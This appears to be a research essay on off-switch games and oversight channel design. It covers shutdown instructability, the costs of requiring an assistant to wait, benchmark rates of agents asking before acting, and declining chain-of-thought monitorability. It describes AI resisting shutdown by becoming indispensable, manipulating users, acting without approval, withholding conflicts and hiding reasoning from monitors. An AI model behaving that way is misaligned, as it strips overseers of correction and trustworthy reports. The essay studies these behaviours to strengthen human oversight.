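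Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define more exactly what it takes for a human to control shutdown. Garber and colleagues keep the assistant's goal fixed and vary what each side knows, whereas Carey and Everitt compare different algorithms for choosing the AI's behaviour. In their model, the AI first does something that may influence the human, she decides whether to request shutdown, and the AI then decides whether to comply. They call it shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

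- **Obedience:** it always shuts down when she asks.
- **Vigilance:** it ensures that she asks whenever, given what she has seen, she would be better off on average with it shut down.
- **Caution:** shutting it down has a value of at least 0 for her on average, so it can't avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

An AI that meets all three conditions never has negative expected value for the human, and Nayebi's result about benefit uses this theorem. But Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant, while Carey and Everitt make the AI responsible for keeping her vigilant. The guarantee is modest in both cases, because a human who always requests shutdown counts as vigilant.

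Carey and Everitt contrast this with shutdown alignment, where the AI shuts down whenever the human's information favours shutdown, whether or not she asks for it. In their running example, a chatbot manipulates its user, works out what she wants from her distorted instruction, and does the opposite of what she said. This serves her well until she wants to be obeyed. Its value to her then falls to −1, compared with 0 for shutting down. They prove that obedience and vigilance together are exactly what protects her against such changes of mind, provided the changes don't make her less vigilant.

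None of the three earlier algorithms they examine guarantees a shutdown instructable AI. One removes the AI's incentive to influence the shutdown request but may let it build helpers that don't shut down. Another fixes that problem but gives the AI no reason to keep the human properly informed. The third is the assistance game, and their proof that it leads to shutdown alignment requires the AI to know the human's values and everything she has observed, so she can have no private information.

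Carey and Everitt's algorithm maximises the task reward subject to the three conditions, and it works whenever some plan can meet them. But the definitions of vigilance and caution depend on the human's true payoff, and they acknowledge that an AI that knew this payoff would have little need for instructions. Nayebi's first four terms don't require the AI to know it.

In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that always waits for a rational human meets all three of Carey and Everitt's conditions and earns 1. The plan that earns 7/4 fails the obedience condition because the assistant runs legacy code immediately, which gives the human no chance to stop it.

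## What the models imply for the design of oversight channels

The designer of an oversight channel can change what each side sees, what each can tell the other, and whether the assistant may go ahead before anyone answers. The table shows how each change affects the best payoff the two can reach together and how often the assistant waits.

| Change | Best payoff (guaranteed) | Waiting | Limiting case (guaranteed) |
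|---|---|---|---|
| Show the human more | Never falls | Can go either way | If she knows everything useful that the assistant knows, it can always wait |
| Show the assistant less | Never rises | Can go either way | If it knows nothing useful that she doesn't, it can always wait |
| Give the assistant more messages | Never falls | Can go either way | If it can report everything, it can always wait |
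| Give the human more messages | Never falls | Can go either way | If she can report everything, it never has to wait |
| Require the assistant to wait | Never rises | It always waits | If it can report everything, the rule costs nothing |

Except in the limiting cases, only requiring the AI to wait has a predictable effect on how often it waits. Garber and colleagues conclude that designers have to weigh deference against payoff separately for each deployment.

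The payoff guarantees assume that the human and the assistant find their best plans. If the human infers nothing from being asked, showing her more information can lower the payoff, and giving the assistant more messages to send achieves nothing because she ignores them. Designers may therefore have to teach users when and why their assistant asks before improving displays or lengthening reports.

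### What a rule of always waiting costs

A designer can make an assistant wait by blocking every unapproved action, or by ranking deference above the task, as Nayebi does. The resulting loss varies a good deal across the examples in earlier sections.

| Game | Always waits | Best pair | Loss | Always waits and reports everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File Deletion | 1 | 7/4 | 43% | 2 |
| Three versions, human sees the full number | 7/6 | 4/3 | 13% | 5/3 |
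| Bug fixing, assistant can't tell "some" from "many" | 3/2 | 5/3 | 10% | 5/3 |
| Bug fixing, assistant sees all three levels | 3/2 | 11/6 | 18% | 11/6 |

In three of these four games, the rule lowers the payoff without preventing any harm. In the File Deletion Game, for example, legacy code runs on version 2.0, where it is useless, with or without the rule. The rule's only effect is to stop the code from running on version 1.0, where it works. The exception is the game in which the assistant can't tell "some" bugs from "many". Without the rule, that assistant interferes with the work of experts who have some bugs.

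We can also put a ceiling on the cost without solving the game. If v is again the average of u_a − u_o given what someone has seen, the rule costs at most

E[max(v(O_H, O_A), 0)] − E[max(v(O_H), 0)]

This is how much the human's decisions would improve if she could see everything the assistant sees. In the File Deletion Game, the improvement is 2 − 1 = 1, and the actual loss from the rule is 3/4. A designer could estimate the improvement by having reviewers decide a sample of past requests twice, first with what they normally see and then with the assistant's findings as well. If the second set of decisions is hardly better, the rule loses little, apart from the reviewers' time.

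### Whether acting without asking does any harm

An optimal pair of plans maximises the human's payoff by definition, so it isn't obvious why it should matter if the assistant doesn't ask. Garber and colleagues raise this objection and answer that understanding an AI's reasons for avoiding shutdown is useful whether or not shutdown would be good. They add that the payoff in the model may leave out part of what the human wants, because most ways of writing down payoffs can't express every preference.

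Whether the second answer works depends on what the payoff leaves out. For example, the human may care about who decides, which the partially observable off-switch game can't represent because an action has the same payoff whether or not she approved it. Suppose she loses d each time the assistant acts without her approval. In the File Deletion Game, the assistant does this half the time, which raises the average payoff by 3/4 before subtracting her loss. Always waiting is therefore better, and the second answer works, if d is above 1.5.

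The payoff may instead leave out a consequence. Suppose legacy code on version 1.0 also deletes a backup, and the assistant's payoff doesn't include that loss. If the backup is worth more than 3 to the human, the assistant's plan earns less than always waiting would. But then the assistant isn't maximising what the human wants, so the objection no longer applies. Asking also prevents the deletion only by luck, since the human's reason for refusing requests on version 1.0 is that modern code would crash the computer, which has nothing to do with the backup.

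Asking the human gives no protection if she would also overlook the backup. Garber and colleagues suggest interpreting the payoff as the function closest to what the human acts to maximise. Under that interpretation, her answers probably omit much of what the payoff omits, which weakens Garber and colleagues' reply.

A better reason to require waiting is that the assistant may have the wrong goal. Suppose its payoff may have the wrong sign, as in Carey's model, while the human keeps the same plan. In the File Deletion Game, a reversed assistant would ask about legacy code, which she approves only where it fails, and would never ask about modern code. They would earn −1/4 on average, compared with 1 if the assistant always had to wait. The table shows how large each problem must be for always waiting to match the best pair.

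| Game | Loss from each unapproved action | Chance of a reversed goal |
|---|---|---|
| File Deletion | 1.5 | 38% |
| Three versions, full number | 0.33 | 13% |
| Bug fixing, "some" and "many" blurred | 0.25 | 8% |
| Bug fixing, all three levels | 1 | 15% |

These games contain no disasters, so they can understate the rule's value as insurance. The rule looks like poor insurance here because few designers would release an assistant with an 8% chance of a reversed goal. If modern code on version 1.0 lost 1,000 instead of 5, the best pair would still earn 7/4, because a correct assistant never runs that code without asking. A reversed one would run it, so the break-even chance in the File Deletion Game would fall from 38% to about 0.3%. The payoff of the best pair therefore doesn't measure how much damage a faulty assistant could do with the same freedom. The rule also helps only if something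 outside the assistant, such as a permission system, enforces it, since we can't count on a faulty assistant to follow it.

### What a full report requires

If the assistant can report everything it has seen, it can always wait for the human's approval without lowering their payoff. The report can be short, because the human only needs to know when to approve. Suppose the assistant has checked 20 yes-or-no facts about some code, and the human knows only whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0. The checks have about a million possible combinations of results, but there are only four possible approval rules: never, only on version 1.0, only on version 2.0, and always. If the assistant tells her which rule fits its findings, they do as well as if it had listed all 20 facts. In general, a human with n possible observations never needs more than 2ⁿ different messages, however much the assistant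 has seen.

A conditional recommendation such as "approve this only if you are on version 1.0" can be as useful as a full report, but only if the assistant knows every relevant thing the user might have seen. Real users know things that nobody thought to list, and a recommendation without reasons gives them nothing to combine with that knowledge. Designers would do well to have the assistant give its main reasons too.

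The human also has to understand the report. In Tong's warehouse example, the operator could do little with a reading from a force sensor. The most useful report describes outcomes she can recognise and judge for herself, such as a 70% chance that the stack will topple and block the aisle. Tong's chief executive may not know that a race condition is a bug that depends on the timing of events, but she can weigh the risk that customers will sometimes be unable to log in.

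In the games, the players have no reason to deceive each other because they share a payoff, but designers of real systems have to find ways to make the AI honest. One approach is to train models to confess their mistakes, but *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) points out that this depends on the model recognising its defects and disclosing them. An assistant that has misunderstood a piece of code can mislead the reader even when its report is sincere.

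Reading a report also takes time, and for some decisions it isn't worth it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* notes that if the user can easily correct the assistant afterwards, acting on a request directly may be best. A designer can therefore make more actions reversible and save people's attention for those that are hard to undo.

### Making requests worth reading

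Tong suggests designing the interface so that people read a request as a warning, or so that requests are scarce and therefore informative. But how informative requests are depends on how many of them are about real hazards, so an assistant that asked rarely but at random would tell the human nothing.

The warehouse example shows how many that might be. The operator stops a retrieval if she thinks the chance of a hazard is above about 34%. If she knows the robot's habits, a request therefore changes her mind only if more than about a third of all its requests concern real hazards. Suppose the robot always asks about hazardous retrievals and also asks about a share r of the safe ones. If q is the proportion of retrievals that are hazardous, she takes its requests seriously only if

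r < (840/430) × q/(1 − q)

If 30% of retrievals involve hazards, the robot could ask about up to 84% of the safe ones. That limit falls to 10% when hazards occur in 5% of retrievals, and to 2% when they occur in 1%. An assistant with a better record must therefore make fewer needless requests.

These limits depend on the payoffs, so they don't carry over directly to other systems. But Anthropic reports a high approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests, which suggests that only a small share of them are real warnings and that a user who treated each one as routine would usually be right.

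This conflicts with the rule of always waiting, because if the assistant has to ask about everything, the human learns nothing from the fact that it is asking. A designer who wants the assistant both to always wait and to give informative warnings can separate warnings from routine approvals, for example with an alert that the assistant uses only when it has found a hazard. The same arithmetic then applies to the alerts. It assumes that the human knows how often the alerts are right, which an interface could show her.

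### Letting the assistant find out for itself

Sometimes the assistant can get the human's information without asking her. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that reads the version number in a log file can get a payoff of 2 without ever waiting for the human, which is the same payoff as always waiting and reporting the type of code. The choice between them therefore depends on factors outside the model. Reading the log file saves the human's time, but she can refuse only if the assistant waits and reports to her.

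Letting an assistant look up a version number is probably safer than letting it decide for itself what the human wants. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent has a reason to weaken human control if it treats its goal as settled and expects no useful correction from people. An assistant that infers preferences from old messages or purchases may become sure of them too soon, like the robot in Benavoli and colleagues' simulations that kept only its best estimate and never waited. A designer can let the assistant consult many sources for facts about the world and still have it check with the human about her aims.

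### Whether current agents ask

No experiment has yet tested Garber and colleagues' propositions. A test would hold the payoffs fixed, change what one side sees, and measure how often the assistant waits. Existing shutdown tests, such as those that *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) reviews, measure whether a model interferes with its shutdown. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) comes closer to testing the results about messages, because it varies whether two agents may share facts, ask for them, do both or do neither. However, both agents are language models, and neither can switch the other off.

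*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) offers a little evidence on what agents do when they know something the user doesn't. It tested open-weights models on tasks in which a stored procedure conflicted with the user's known preferences. In 1,383 runs, the agents stopped to ask 5.9% of the time, mentioned the conflict 5.1% of the time and disclosed nothing in the other 89%. Some of the conflicts were minor, such as whether to answer in a data format or in plain words, so asking wouldn't always have been worth the interruption. But even a short note would have let the user notice the problem. When the agents resolved the conflict by calling a tool, they almost never wrote any text with the call. A designer could require the agent to include a short explanation with every such call.

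More studies cover the opposite case, in which the user has information the agent needs. Agents usually ask too little in this case too. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On tasks about finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in about 12%, and the other models in 5% or fewer. Only 24% of all the questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with an unreadable placeholder and let agents ask about it. GPT-5.6-Sol still took an ordinary action in 37% to 95% of its responses, depending on the environment. Some models wrote that the task was missing and went ahead anyway.

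An agent that behaves like this seems not to recognise when an answer would help, unlike the assistant in the off-switch game, which skips a request because it can predict that the answer won't help. If so, better training could make such agents ask more, even if they and the human had the same information as before. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) supports this. It reports that a 32-billion-parameter model became better at seeking help after being rewarded for asking about gaps that only a person could fill.

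Explicit instructions also have a large effect on whether agents ask before acting. On tasks in *PersonaCUABench* that required the agents to carry out an action, they asked first in 78% of cases when the user had said they wanted to review it, and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. But this means they failed to ask in about a fifth of the cases where the user wanted a review, whereas the rule in the off-switch models is to always wait. For actions that could do serious damage, a block in the software would be more dependable than a request in the prompt.

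How often an agent asks is a poor measure of its judgement in practice as well as in theory. *CLEAT* (2026) compared methods for teaching agents to ask for clarification, and found that methods with similar rates of asking could differ widely in how well they recognised when a question was needed. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes models that ask a question and then answer it themselves, or just restate what the user said. A designer who counts requests should therefore also check whether the human had a real chance to answer and whether her answer changed anything.

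### What visible reasoning tells an overseer

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. An overseer, or a program working for her, can read this to learn what the assistant has seen without relying on its report. In off-switch games, this adds to her observation. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring chains of thought alongside other safety methods, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity might not last.

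In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind that post, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

One reason is that models can do more without writing anything down. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models could manage about 6 minutes' worth at most. Models are also getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still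 described their lack of control as reassuring. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. The November paper's measures are imperfect, and AISI tested control by telling models what to leave out, so neither the paper nor AISI's tests show how often models hide things unprompted.

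If written reasoning reveals less, the human's observation becomes noisier. The best payoff she and the assistant can achieve then can't rise, but the assistant may wait for her decision more often or less often. The more practical problem is that she loses a way to check the assistant's reports, and the case for always waiting depends largely on those reports. A designer can make up for some of this loss with evidence the assistant doesn't write, such as system logs and independent test results.
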